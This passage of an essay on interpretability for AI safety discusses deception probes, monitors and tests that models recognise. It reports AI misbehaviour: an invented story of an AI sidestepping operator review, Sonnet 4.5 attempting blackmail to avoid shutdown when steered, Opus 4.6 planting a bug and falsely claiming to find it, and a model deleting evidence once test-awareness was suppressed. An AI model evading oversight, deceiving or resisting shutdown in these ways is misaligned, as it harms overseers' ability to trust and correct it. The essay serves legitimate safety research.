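| Role-play with a reason to deceive (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to the question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| von Klinski and colleagues' new data | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Scores near zero in the last column mean a probe almost always rated the wrong answer that followed the instructions as more truthful. To prevent this, von Klinski and colleagues trained their own probe partly on examples with instructions to give a wrong answer. Its training data covered only city locations, Spanish vocabulary and chemical symbols, but it worked for many kinds of false beliefs. This is good evidence that a model's knowledge of simple facts has a compact readout.

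It is much weaker evidence about deception. A model that plays a flat-earther because the user asked it to isn't misleading the user, yet the new probe is designed to flag its answers. The researchers also built the probe to resist the confusions they tested for, and they expect there are others. On Gemma 4 31B, the probe based on "Did you lie?" did almost perfectly on all three tests for such confusions, but scored only 0.171 when the answers shared a character description.

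Liars' Bench (2025) collects several kinds of lie. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes three of them. When a user says they intend harm, a model may deny knowing an answer or choose a different answer from its usual one. A model may also claim the opposite of its established description of itself. According to *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), detectors that work on one kind of lie often fail on another, especially when the transcript alone doesn't reveal the lie.

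### What counts as an example?

To test a deception detector, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody yet has enough such examples for strategic deception.

Deception may not be one thing, partly because deceptive behaviour can be a reflex. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators without planning to. A dog may whine at the door because whining has led to playing in the garden, not because it wants its owner to think it needs the toilet. To tell the difference, an experimenter could see whether the dog gives up when its owner is clearly sceptical. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have learned a response to her name without trying to make her believe anything.

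Role-play can also be mistaken for deception. In one test, a prompt tells the model that it is a secret agent whose facility has had a security incident, and the president asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that everything was secure, but also described its rigid posture and the adrenaline in its veins. It appears to have been writing a story, in which case it wasn't deceiving anyone.

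A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise. They argue that Gemini may have been answering honestly according to a new belief. The same problem arises with training. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reports evidence that models trained to lie for such tests may not hold the beliefs they are supposed to be lying about.

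A model's written chain of thought sometimes includes an explicit intention to mislead someone, which is enough to label the response deceptive. But labels based only on such statements would mark all unstated deception as honest. A detector could match those labels perfectly and still miss deception that doesn't appear in the chain of thought, which is where a detector is most needed.

### A plan with no deceptive step

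An AI might also deceive people without having any part that specialises in deception. Soares (2023) argues in *Deep Deceptiveness* that deceptiveness is not a simple property of thoughts. If misleading its operators would help an AI achieve its goals, that is a fact about the world. An AI that is good at finding and exploiting useful facts will tend to find and exploit this one too.

He illustrates this with an invented story. In it, developers have trained an AI to suppress any thought that looks like the beginning of deception. The AI designs biology experiments and sends instructions to a laboratory run by people.

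1. The AI is about to send an unusually long set of instructions. It routinely checks its plans for flaws, and notices that longer messages have led to disproportionately longer delays.
2. The delays happen because the operators review long messages and often discard them. The AI has no memory of the discarded ones. Extrapolating from the delays it remembers, it estimates a chance of more than 1 per cent that its message will block the laboratory for 200 years.
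3. It investigates and finds that unfamiliar instructions cause longer delays, and that the delays have something to do with the operators. Whenever its next thought would be about getting past their review, the filter cuts it off.
4. A monitoring process notices that a useful line of thought keeps stalling. It tries a general technique for difficult problems, which is to translate them into an abstract form and solve them there.
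5. The abstract form is a graph. It has a point for each operator and weights for how carefully they check messages. A search through this graph finds a solution, which is to send a dozen or so small requests first and the long one afterwards, on a particular weekday.

The AI has found a way to avoid scrutiny using only habits that are useful elsewhere. The filter missed this because it had never learned to recognise deception in a graph. Extending the filter to graphs might make the AI worse at strategy games or at routing network traffic.

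Similarly, the satellite navigation program will avoid police checkpoints if the roads with checkpoints take ten minutes longer, though none of its 500 bytes of code concerns the police. Someone looking for an evasion mechanism in the code would find nothing. To notice the evasion, they would have to look at the chosen route and know what was on the roads it avoided.

If Soares is right, the planner could be compact without deception being a separate mechanism. To detect deception, an analyst would have to read the plans and understand their effects on people, which requires knowledge of the world. Even a detector of intentions might miss the plan in the story, because the graph represents how carefully operators check but doesn't represent their false beliefs.

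Soares calls the details of his story unlikely, and the story isn't evidence of how real models reason. Mark Xu, another alignment researcher, asked why the AI would get around its filter in an exotic way rather than a more mundane one. He also thought most people who want honest AI hope to train it to report its internal workings faithfully, which goes further than penalising deceptive behaviour. Soares replied that such honesty might not keep pace with the AI's growing abilities either.

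He sees two possible solutions. Developers could build an AI with goals that deception would not serve, which depends on getting the goals right. Or they could understand its thinking well enough to notice when harmless patterns start to combine into deception, which requires far more than finding one feature.

### From computations to intentions

Angelou and Smith (2025), in *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, raise a more general difficulty. Calling a system deceptive describes it in terms of beliefs and aims, while mechanistic interpretability describes the steps of a computation. A detector has to connect the two descriptions.

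In some models, one direction in activation space reliably triggers refusals, so an analyst can treat it as the decision to refuse. But an intention could also consist of many simpler states, or the network could represent it in several overlapping ways.

Deception might have no representation of its own in a model. A chess program may often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent can predict this habit, but the program may have no feature for it, because each attack can emerge separately from its search through possible moves. If a model's deceptions arose in this way, a probe trained on some of them might not recognise others.

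Angelou and Smith therefore suggest studying, one at a time, the abilities that deception requires, such as modelling oneself and other people. Some of these abilities may have simple representations even if deception as a whole does not.

In the comments, one reader objected that a detector can be useful long before anyone solves the general problem. The reader argued that if researchers could at least detect when a model believes one thing and says the opposite, they would catch every intentional lie, and that strategic deception is a kind of intentional lying. Smith doubted both parts. Looking up whether a model believes that Paris is in France may be easy, but it could be much harder for a claim such as "this safeguard is adequate". A speaker can also deceive without lying, either by saying whatever the listener wants to hear without caring whether it is true, or by staying silent, as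 the van seller did.

Another commenter expected many partial solutions to be very useful in practice. Smith agreed that he may have been overconfident, and that a probe trained on labelled examples of one undesirable behaviour might not need a general theory of intentions. Anthropic's monitoring supports this, since investigators used its features to find transcripts that deserved a closer look. A partial detector can be good at finding such transcripts even though the absence of flags is only weak evidence that a model is honest.

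## Can the compact parts be found and read without understanding the rest?

Suppose a large language model contains a small planner. To make use of it, an analyst would have to find it among billions of weights, read its plans, and show that nothing else in the network could cause the same kind of harm. The analyst could do the first two and still fail at the third. In the chess network Leela, for example, researchers could read the look-ahead even when a heuristic elsewhere in the network determined the move.

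### Finding a mechanism by how often it runs

If the route planner's memory were copied into one unlabelled block of about a gigabyte, the 500 bytes of code would be one part in two million. An analyst could still find them by recording which bytes the program reads as it plans each trip. Trips across Leeds and Lyon use different roads, so the code would be nearly all that the program reads for both.

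Michaud's 2026 essay offers a similar hope for neural networks, based on the idea that superposition lets a network imitate a much larger one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI describe this as the hypothesis that ordinary, "dense" models approximate the computations of a larger, sparse network. Each neuron in that larger network would have one job and connect to only a few others.

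A bigger real network can imitate a bigger imagined one, and Michaud asks how often the imagined network's additional neurons are active. If each is active on one token in a thousand, 100 million tokens of text contain 100,000 examples of it, and a fairly small dictionary trained on that text might recover it. If most are active on at most one token in a billion, analysts will need ever larger dictionaries and more text, and interpretability would become much harder as models grow.

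Looking for frequently used mechanisms narrows the search for a planner but doesn't complete it. The route planner only plans routes, whereas a language model also handles commas and verb endings on nearly every page. An analyst who found all the model's frequently used mechanisms would still have to work out which ones were involved in planning.

### A danger that appears once in a billion tokens

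A dangerous behaviour may be rare even if the model's planner is in constant use. Someone may have trained the model to show it only after a secret phrase, or it may need an unusual opportunity, such as access to the model's own weights.

Suppose the behaviour occurs on one token in a billion, and researchers train a sparse autoencoder on 100 million tokens. They should expect 0.1 examples. The chance of having none at all is

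(1 − 10⁻⁹)^(10⁸) ≈ e^−0.1 ≈ 0.90

and even if one example does turn up, a single token has almost no influence on the dictionary. To collect a thousand examples, the researchers would need about a trillion tokens, 10,000 times as many. A service that handled a trillion tokens a day would meanwhile produce the behaviour about a thousand times a day.

Finding no examples in 100 million tokens shows only, at 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below about 3 in 100 million, which would still allow up to 30,000 cases a day on the same service. Researchers can improve their chances by writing test prompts instead of sampling ordinary text, but they have to guess what to write, and a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 4 × 10³⁷ eight-word phrases.

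However, a rare behaviour may rely on machinery the model uses often. A model that waits years for a chance to copy its weights might plan the theft with the same planner it uses to fix software. Researchers could then find the planner by studying ordinary tasks, record its contents whenever it ran, and look for alarming plans, without needing earlier examples of the behaviour. This is the best reason to think that finding a frequently used mechanism would help with rare dangers. This approach works only if researchers can read the plans and the model uses the planner for the dangerous behaviour.

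### Could the world model be the readable part?

Plans consist of concepts, many of which come from the long tail. Suppose an analyst finds that a software agent plans to change some passwords before an audit. This could be routine security work or an attempt to lock the auditors out. The analyst can't tell which without knowing what the passwords protect and what the auditors need to see.

In *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis expects an advanced AI's world model to be orderly and readable, and its heuristics and goals to be much harder to interpret. The usual hope is the opposite, that planning will be easy to understand and world knowledge hard.

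Ruthenis argues that when two complicated systems work together, they need a stable format for the messages they exchange. A planner might need any fact in the world model, so it must be able to use all of them. He gives the example of an AI that plays chess against people while arguing with them. A heated argument may distract an opponent, so the AI gains by combining its knowledge of chess and of arguments. If the planner and all the heuristics have to use the same concepts, those concepts need a consistent format. An analyst who worked out the format might be able to read the whole world model, instead of decoding it one feature at a time.

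There is no similar pressure on the inside of a heuristic. Other parts of the system depend on its inputs and outputs, but what happens in between can be "totally incomprehensible and ad-hoc". Ruthenis expects plans to be somewhat easier to read than heuristics, because a planner has to be able to use its own earlier plans. But their format might be complicated and quite unlike anything people use.

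He agrees that search is probably fairly simple. But with a readable world model, developers might not have to find the AI's own search procedure. They could keep only the world model and write a new search procedure to run on it. Van Melle did the reverse with MYCIN when he kept its inference engine and replaced its medical rules.

One objection is that a powerful AI's world model would be too complicated to read. Shane Legg proved in 2006 that a program that can learn to predict every sequence up to a given level of complexity must be roughly that complex. Ruthenis replies that something can be very complex and still be easy to navigate, as Wikipedia is. The English edition has about seven million articles, but if the titles are in alphabetical order, a reader can find any of them in at most 23 steps by repeatedly halving the list.

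That answers the objection about size, but Wikipedia is easy to navigate partly because people chose its titles for other people. An AI could organise its knowledge by concepts that don't match ours. Ruthenis himself points out that there are many useful ways to group the same things. People can be sorted by country, profession or politics, for example, and nobody could work out what a mathematician is from categories based on nationality. One commenter on his essay argues that an AI may therefore have several concepts that roughly match a human one, and lack others because its training never required them. An analyst looking for the concept of a healthy patient might find one concept for patients who are well, another for patients with normal test results, and a third for patients who have stopped reporting symptoms. To choose between them, the analyst would have to study how each one connects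 to the rest of the world model.

Ruthenis accepts that this might be a serious problem for a concept as muddled as human values. He expects other useful targets, such as corrigibility (roughly, willingness to accept correction), to be more concrete.

Ruthenis also describes some evidence against a unified world model. After researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it gave the new location when asked about the tower, but didn't mention the tower when asked about Rome. Edits to facts about cheese didn't carry over to particular cheeses either. He thinks current models may have a unified world model that nobody has found, or may not be capable enough to need one. Either could be true, but these explanations could also be used to explain away almost any negative result.

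### Showing that nothing is missing

An analyst who finds one planner in a network can't rule out a second without accounting for everything the network does, and it isn't clear how long that account would be. *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, takes up this question.

ARC's example is a model that predicts that a camera will show a smiling face. It may do so because it predicts that someone will be standing in front of the camera, or because it predicts that someone will tamper with the camera so that it shows a picture of a smiling face. A useful explanation has to distinguish between these two cases. People don't have to understand the explanation, as long as a computer can check it. For a simple behaviour of GPT-3, we might therefore hope for an explanation no larger than the model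 itself, which has 175 billion parameters.

ARC thinks even this hope isn't quite plausible, because a short set of rules can produce regularities whose explanations are much longer than the rules. In the Game of Life, each cell in a grid is either on or off. At every step, an on cell stays on only if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and an off cell turns on only if exactly three are. Describing these rules takes perhaps 200 bits, but they produce gliders, small groups of cells that move diagonally across the grid. Explaining why activity in one place tends to follow activity in another might require mentioning gliders, and other regularities might depend on a particular pattern of 250 cells. An explanation of what a compact planner does could likewise be much longer than a description of the planner.

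ARC suggested a weaker hope that finding an explanation never takes more work than finding the model and running it. Gliders only matter in a grid large enough for them to appear by chance, so a search through a similar number of random patterns should find one too. If this holds in general, developers could train an explanation alongside the model, and the explanation would grow as the model did. ARC had neither a strong argument that this would always work nor a convincing counterexample.

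Even if this approach worked, it wouldn't let us read the compact parts without explaining the rest of the model. An explanation of everything a model does would still be enormous, although a computer rather than a person would have to process it. ARC also thinks that retargeting a model's search would require a qualitatively different kind of interpretability.

Sparse autoencoders are far from a complete account of a model's activations. GPT-4 made much worse predictions when it ran on reconstructed activations. This implies that the reconstruction error, x − x̂, contained much of what makes GPT-4 better than a weaker model, so an analyst can't dismiss the error as noise.

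A better average score wouldn't solve the problem, either. If a dictionary completely missed a mechanism that accounts for the whole activation vector on one token in a billion, the share of the activations left unexplained would increase by only about one billionth.

### A small space of words

Analysts could manage without understanding the whole model if it did all its deliberate reasoning in one readable place. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) describe a candidate for such a place in Anthropic's Claude models. They compare it to the global workspace proposed in neuroscience, which would make a few things at a time available to many specialised processes in the brain.

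Their tool, the Jacobian lens, finds directions in activation space that make the model more likely to say a particular token, either immediately or later. It works as follows:

1. Take the activations h at some layer ℓ and token t. Calculate how a small change in each of these numbers would affect each number in the final layer, at that token and every later one. This table of effects is a Jacobian matrix.
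2. Average these matrices over many tokens in a thousand prompts: J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], where t′ is t or any later token.
3. Multiply the result by W_U, the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is then a direction for one token.

To read an activation vector h, the researchers calculate softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h)) and list the tokens with the highest probabilities. Here, "norm" rescales the vector and "softmax" converts scores to probabilities. Averaging over many contexts should identify what the model is generally disposed to produce text about, rather than what it will output next.

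When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" appeared in the readout from its middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues then swapped the activation's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions that each required an unstated intermediate step, such swaps made the new answer the model's top answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

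The method also changed a planned rhyme, much like the earlier experiment with "rabbit" and "habit". Replacing the planned word "fight" with "light" changed the end of a line from "the coming fight" to "the morning light".

The *J-space* is the researchers' name for everything that can be written as a combination of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activations but has a disproportionate effect on this kind of reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues found the representation of each unstated concept without using the lens, then split it into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The inside part typically explained 10 to 15 per cent of the representation's variance, but swapping only that part changed the answer as intended in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the much larger outside part did so in 28 per cent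 of trials, and in only 6 per cent when they also prevented it from affecting the J-space.

Some of the results fit Ruthenis's prediction of a common format. The same edit, replacing "France" with "China", changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps like this succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the edit. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. Many parts of the network therefore seem to share a format for some concepts, but that format may not cover the whole world model.

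The J-space is compact mainly as a way to intervene on the model's reasoning. Swapping two directions can redirect a whole chain of reasoning, but the experiments don't yield a short description of the mechanisms that put concepts into the J-space or use them afterwards. Gurnee and colleagues say they haven't identified the mechanism that determines what enters it.

### What happens outside it

Much of what a model does doesn't require the J-space. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked to name a famous author who wrote in the language of the passage, the model chose Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often in both tasks, so a concept can be present in the J-space without the model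 using it.

In another experiment, the model continued a text with lines of roughly equal length. It broke its lines in about the right places without any numbers appearing in the readout. When the model was asked how long a line was, numbers did appear there, and changing them changed its answer. The model evidently tracks line length some other way and brings the number into the J-space only to report it or reason about it.

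To test the J-space as a whole, the researchers removed the ten most active directions at each token across a range of layers. With the widest range, accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell to nearly zero. Performance on multiple-choice knowledge tests and on judging whether a text was positive or negative hardly changed, nor did most next-word predictions in ordinary text. This complicates Michaud's hope that the mechanisms relevant to safety will be the ones used on many inputs, because the J-space has contents almost all the time but most of the model's work doesn't seem to depend on them.

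For safety, it matters whether dangerous reasoning goes through the J-space. In a test scenario, Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant that learned from emails that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the assistant down. Before the model had written anything, "leverage", "threat" and "survival" appeared in the readout, and so did "fake" and "fictional". The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. When the researchers removed the directions for words like "fake", it attempted blackmail in 13 runs.

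In another case, Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in a program, then decided to insert one and claim to have found it. The word "panic" appeared in the readout as the model changed course, and "fake" appeared before the model had written anything that suggested deception.

In both cases, unusual behaviour shows up in a frequently used place, where an analyst could notice it without having trained a detector on it. But Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that monitoring the J-space is enough. If training rewarded a harmful behaviour often enough, the behaviour might become as automatic as breaking lines in the right place and no longer go through the J-space. Leela's tendency to override its look-ahead with safe moves is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

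Even when the relevant concepts are in the J-space, they can be hard to interpret. The lens has directions only for single tokens, so "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, appears as two separate words. A concept without a suitable word may not appear clearly. The readout is also just a list that doesn't show how the concepts are related. The words "agent", "auditor" and "deceive" could mean that the agent plans to deceive the auditor, or that it suspects the auditor of deceiving it. Some readouts make no sense to the researchers, and those from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly uninterpretable. Researchers don't know whether those early layers lack concepts of this kind or the lens can't read them.

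### Translating activations into sentences

Other tools describe activations in whole sentences. One method inserts an activation vector into a prompt and has the model explain the vector. Another trains a model to answer questions about activations, using examples for which researchers know the answers. A natural language autoencoder, the tool Anthropic used on Claude Mythos Preview, turns an activation vector into text and then tries to reconstruct the vector from the text alone. The better the reconstruction, the more of the vector's information the text must have preserved.

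Sentences can express what a list of words can't, including who plans to deceive whom. But Gurnee and colleagues say that methods that describe activations in sentences take much more compute and can confabulate, producing descriptions with no basis in the activations. Anthropic's warning about its descriptions of Mythos Preview shows that confabulation is a practical problem.

Such errors are especially hard to catch in descriptions of plans. A language model describing an agent's activations during a security task could fill in a plausible motive based on what such agents usually think about. The reconstruction might still be good, because one accurate phrase could preserve most of the information even if the rest of the sentence is invented. These tools are therefore better suited to suggesting explanations than to confirming them. An analyst could test a description by changing the activations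 and checking whether the behaviour changes as the description implies.

### Building the sparse network

Gao and colleagues tried to train a sparse network directly, rather than infer the imagined sparse network from a dense one. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had just a few connections.

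They trained these models on Python code and chose 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest set of components, or circuit, that could still perform it when every other component was fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well.

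The circuit for quotation marks has only 12 components and 9 connections. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects both single and double quotation marks. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. Removing only these components severely damaged the model's performance on the task.

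A person can read this circuit completely, and reading another one led to a useful prediction. In that second circuit, the model decides how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model treat a nested list as a flat one. The model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability.

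These circuits are short to describe and confined to few parts, but they don't show that one can ignore the rest of the network. The four main parts of the quotation mark circuit have 41 connections to other components, and the task uses only 9 of them. Some of the components also respond to other things in ordinary code. Encouragingly, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that people can explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights one at a time, far more than in dense models. But it also notes that one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each.

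The main obstacle is the compute that weight-sparse models need. Gao and colleagues describe these models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and doubt they will ever match the most capable models. The team hasn't scaled them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. The tasks are also much simpler than planning, and the team chose the three circuits it studied by hand because they looked simple.

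The team has tried training a sparse model as a translation of an existing dense one. At every layer, a "bridge" converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. The training objective is for the pair to reproduce the dense model's predictions even when each model runs only part of the computation. The results are preliminary, and fully translating a large model would presumably take a great deal of compute.

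A member of the team has suggested adapting the method to explain only very small but important parts of a model. This could save most of the resources the method uses, and it is close to what the argument for compactness requires. But researchers would first have to know which parts were important. For the Python tasks, they had plenty of examples of each behaviour, which the algorithm used to identify the components that mattered. They might have no examples of a behaviour that appears once in a billion tokens.

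## What does this imply for interpretability as a safety method?

A safety team could use a model's internals to raise an alarm, debug a known failure, change what the model pursues, or guarantee that nothing dangerous is present. Only some of these uses require planning to be compact.

An alarm needs a small handle that works in new situations, but it only has to read the handle, not change it. It can be useful even if it is fairly unreliable. Suppose one transcript in 100,000 contains serious misbehaviour, and an alarm catches half of these while also flagging one innocent transcript in 1,000. Out of ten million transcripts, 100 would be bad, and the alarm would flag 50 of them along with about 10,000 innocent ones. Reviewers or another model could read that many, and the company would learn of a problem it might otherwise have missed, although the alarm would still miss the other 50 bad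 transcripts.

Debugging starts from a known failure, so the team can compare runs that go wrong with similar runs that don't. Repair is easier when the cause is confined to a few parts of the model, because the team can examine all of them and fix them without disturbing much else. If thousands of small habits cause the failure, retraining is probably more practical.

Changing a model's goal requires a separable goal representation that, when edited, changes what the model pursues. This representation also has to be the only thing keeping the model directed at the old goal, because a second copy or habits left over from training could undo the edit.

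Guaranteeing that a model is safe requires a complete account of how it works. None of the four kinds of compactness is enough to provide one, because a hidden danger could lie outside the compact part.

### Understanding the whole network

Leo Gao, one of the OpenAI researchers behind the weight-sparse models, wants to understand neural networks completely. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he compares behavioural experiments to debugging a program by making it print messages as it runs. Each message provides a few bits of information, and together they can mislead. With a proper debugger, a programmer can quickly see which assumptions were wrong. Gao thinks this advantage matters most when two explanations fit the same behaviour, as when a model may be scheming (hiding its real aims behind good behaviour).

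Gao's other reason is that future AI will probably look very different from today's. If developers don't know why a safety method works, they can't tell when it will stop working. He likens relying on a method they don't understand to fixing broken software by toggling settings until it runs.

Gao also thinks progress is measurable. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of over two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, for a total of more than 1,500 channels. The weight-sparse models use about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviours of roughly similar complexity. He acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect because his team built new models to be readable instead of explaining existing ones. Every current method still scores zero on the strictest tests of understanding. He hopes to reach a fully interpretable GPT-1 and use the lessons from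 it to build an interpretable GPT-2.

Gao doesn't seem to rely on planning being compact, since he wants to explain everything else too. His main obstacle is the long tail of knowledge. One commenter objected that AIs inherit much of the world's detail, so no person could hold a full account of an AI in mind. A person could look up only the details relevant to each question, but would then have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere invalidates the answer. Approximate arguments are also difficult, because networks often compensate when a researcher disables a component, and some attention heads work against the answer that others support.

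Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has a less demanding aim. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) describes an "MRI for AI", a scan that would have a high probability of finding many kinds of problem, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model, try to correct what they found, and scan it again. Amodei bet strongly that this would be possible within 5 to 10 years, and he gave Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.

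Amodei also wrote that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. Anthropic had found just over 30 million in Claude 3 Sonnet, or about 3 per cent of a billion. A scan could catch most problems before anyone found the remaining concepts, but only if the dangerous mechanisms were easier to find than most or the scan could detect them without a full list. Amodei doesn't say he is counting on this, but some form of compactness would make his timetable more plausible.

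### How much is enough?

In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a 2023 dialogue, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind defends the field against two sceptics, Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The sceptics' main argument is about how much of a model an explanation has to cover.

To test an explanation, researchers can replace part of a network with what the explanation predicts it will do, then measure how much performance remains. But most of a language model's score comes from easy things, such as grammar and common words. On a scale where a model that knows only how common each word is scores 0 and GPT-4 scores 100, sceptics roughly estimate that GPT-3.5 would score about 98. An explanation that scored 95 would therefore leave out more than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and what it left out could include the dangerous abilities.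 In Nanda's best example, the explanation of a single attention head recovered 77 per cent of the head's effect, and a more specific version recovered only 30 to 40 per cent.

Nanda replied that GPT-4 is probably much better than GPT-3.5 in a few crucial places rather than slightly better everywhere. If so, researchers could concentrate on those places. He cited the work on quanta by Michaud and colleagues, though they had studied much smaller models.

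The dialogue also discusses an idea very close to the argument for compactness, that perhaps researchers could explain more than 98 per cent of the safety-relevant components and ignore the others. The objection is that explaining those components so thoroughly seems very hard without understanding the ones they interact with, such as the heuristics that suggest plans to a planner.

A commenter on the dialogue suggests a finding that could answer this objection, namely that a fairly small set of variables *screens off* one part of a network from everything else. Anyone who knew the values of those variables could then predict what that part would do without examining the rest of the network. The route planner has such a boundary, because its code uses the map only through lists of neighbouring junctions and distances. Anthropic's J-space is the nearest candidate in a language model, but the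 experiments on it didn't identify a boundary around a planner.

The sceptics also think that even if interpretability did well as a field, its evidence *against* scheming would be unlikely to shift the odds by more than a factor of ten. A shift that large would lower a 20 per cent probability of scheming to about 2.4 per cent. They think it is easier to show that a model *is* scheming, for example by using its internals to find an input that makes it try to take over.

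Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has doubted mechanistic interpretability for years, so he left it out of a 2021 list of unsolved problems in AI safety. Even if planning is compact, his case and that of the Redwood sceptics would hold if nobody could explain planning separately, or if explaining it told developers too little about the rest of the model.

### Starting from a safety problem

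Nanda later moved some way towards the sceptics' view. In December 2025, his team at Google DeepMind announced that it had turned from complete reverse engineering to specific safety problems. The team said each project should have a *proxy task*, something measurable on today's models that would represent progress towards a real safety goal. It also said researchers should try prompting, steering, probes and reading the chain of thought before more elaborate methods.

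The team changed course partly because of its experience with sparse autoencoders. It had spent much of 2024 on them, judging them mostly by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of features. Its prediction that classifiers built from these features would hold up better in unfamiliar situations was largely wrong. The team still values sparse autoencoders for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, but when it already knows what it is looking for, it prefers to build a dataset for the purpose.

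Some critics think this gives up understanding to pursue metrics. One commenter complained that much of the field was pursuing measurable subgoals and had stopped hoping to solve the underlying problem. The commenter pointed out that Newton could not have predicted what understanding mechanics would be good for. Another replied that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from incremental work. The team accepts that a proxy can mislead. For example, a lie detector that recognised only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss real deception.

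A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that if developers find a warning signal and then change the model until the signal disappears, they may teach the model to hide the behaviour behind the signal instead of abandoning it. The commenter hopes that deeper understanding would let developers correct the cause of the behaviour.

The pragmatic approach seems to need only ways to detect and influence planning. This is an inference, but probes and steering can work whether planning has a short description or a very long one.

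*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* proposes a compromise in which an AI assistant learns to predict a model's behaviour from its activations. One part of the assistant compresses the activations into a short list of concepts, and another part answers people's questions using only that list. The assistant could learn as much of the long tail as it needed, so only the list would have to be compact, not the model's planner. People would still have to check whether the list omitted anything important.

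### A model that recognised its tests

The Google DeepMind team's motivating example is work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025). One test used 100 *honeypots*, invented scenarios in which a model has a motive and an opportunity to misbehave. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11 per cent of them. Sonnet 4.5 never did, but in more than 80 per cent of them it wrote that it seemed to be in a test. According to Fortune (2025), Apollo Research, which also tested Sonnet 4.5, couldn't rule out that this awareness partly explained the model's low rate of deception.

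Ignoring the answers that mentioned a test wouldn't have solved the problem, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic therefore looked for the recognition inside the model:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of a version of Sonnet 4.5 saved during post-training, the training that follows pretraining.
2. Run an early version and the final version on the same scenarios, and rank the features by how much their average activation had increased.
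3. Work out what the top features represent from the texts that activate them and the words they make more likely.

Several features with large increases on the misalignment tests represented fake or suspicious content, fiction, machine-generated text, or discussions of AI safety. Features changed very little on ordinary pretraining documents. Anthropic measured activations for the honeypots only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about being tested could not have activated the features.

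A comparison of outputs supported this. For each possible next token, the researchers calculated

z = z_new + α(z_new − z_old)

where z_new and z_old are the scores that the new and old models give the token. When α is 0, this is simply the new model, and higher values exaggerate whatever has changed. The exaggerated model mentioned testing more often, and often earlier in its answer.

The researchers then suppressed 14 directions, one at a time, by steering the model away from each at every token. Ten were autoencoder features, and the other four were differences in activations between contrasting prompts. In one pair, the first prompt described the assistant as an AI undergoing testing in a simulated conversation, and the second described it as talking with a user.

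| Test | Sonnet 4.5 mentions testing | Misbehaves normally | Misbehaves with a direction suppressed | Sonnet 4 misbehaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% | about 11% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | not given |

On the honeypots, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention testing less. Only some of these suppressions led to misbehaviour, mostly at rates of 1 to 5 per cent. Steering along ten random features at the same strength as the other features led to no misbehaviour, so the effect wasn't just general damage from steering.

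In one honeypot, the model played a company assistant that had been giving proprietary techniques to students and could delete the evidence without leaving a record. Normally it refused, without mentioning a test. When the researchers suppressed the activation direction associated with testing, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. This suggests that it had silently recognised the test and that this affected its behaviour.

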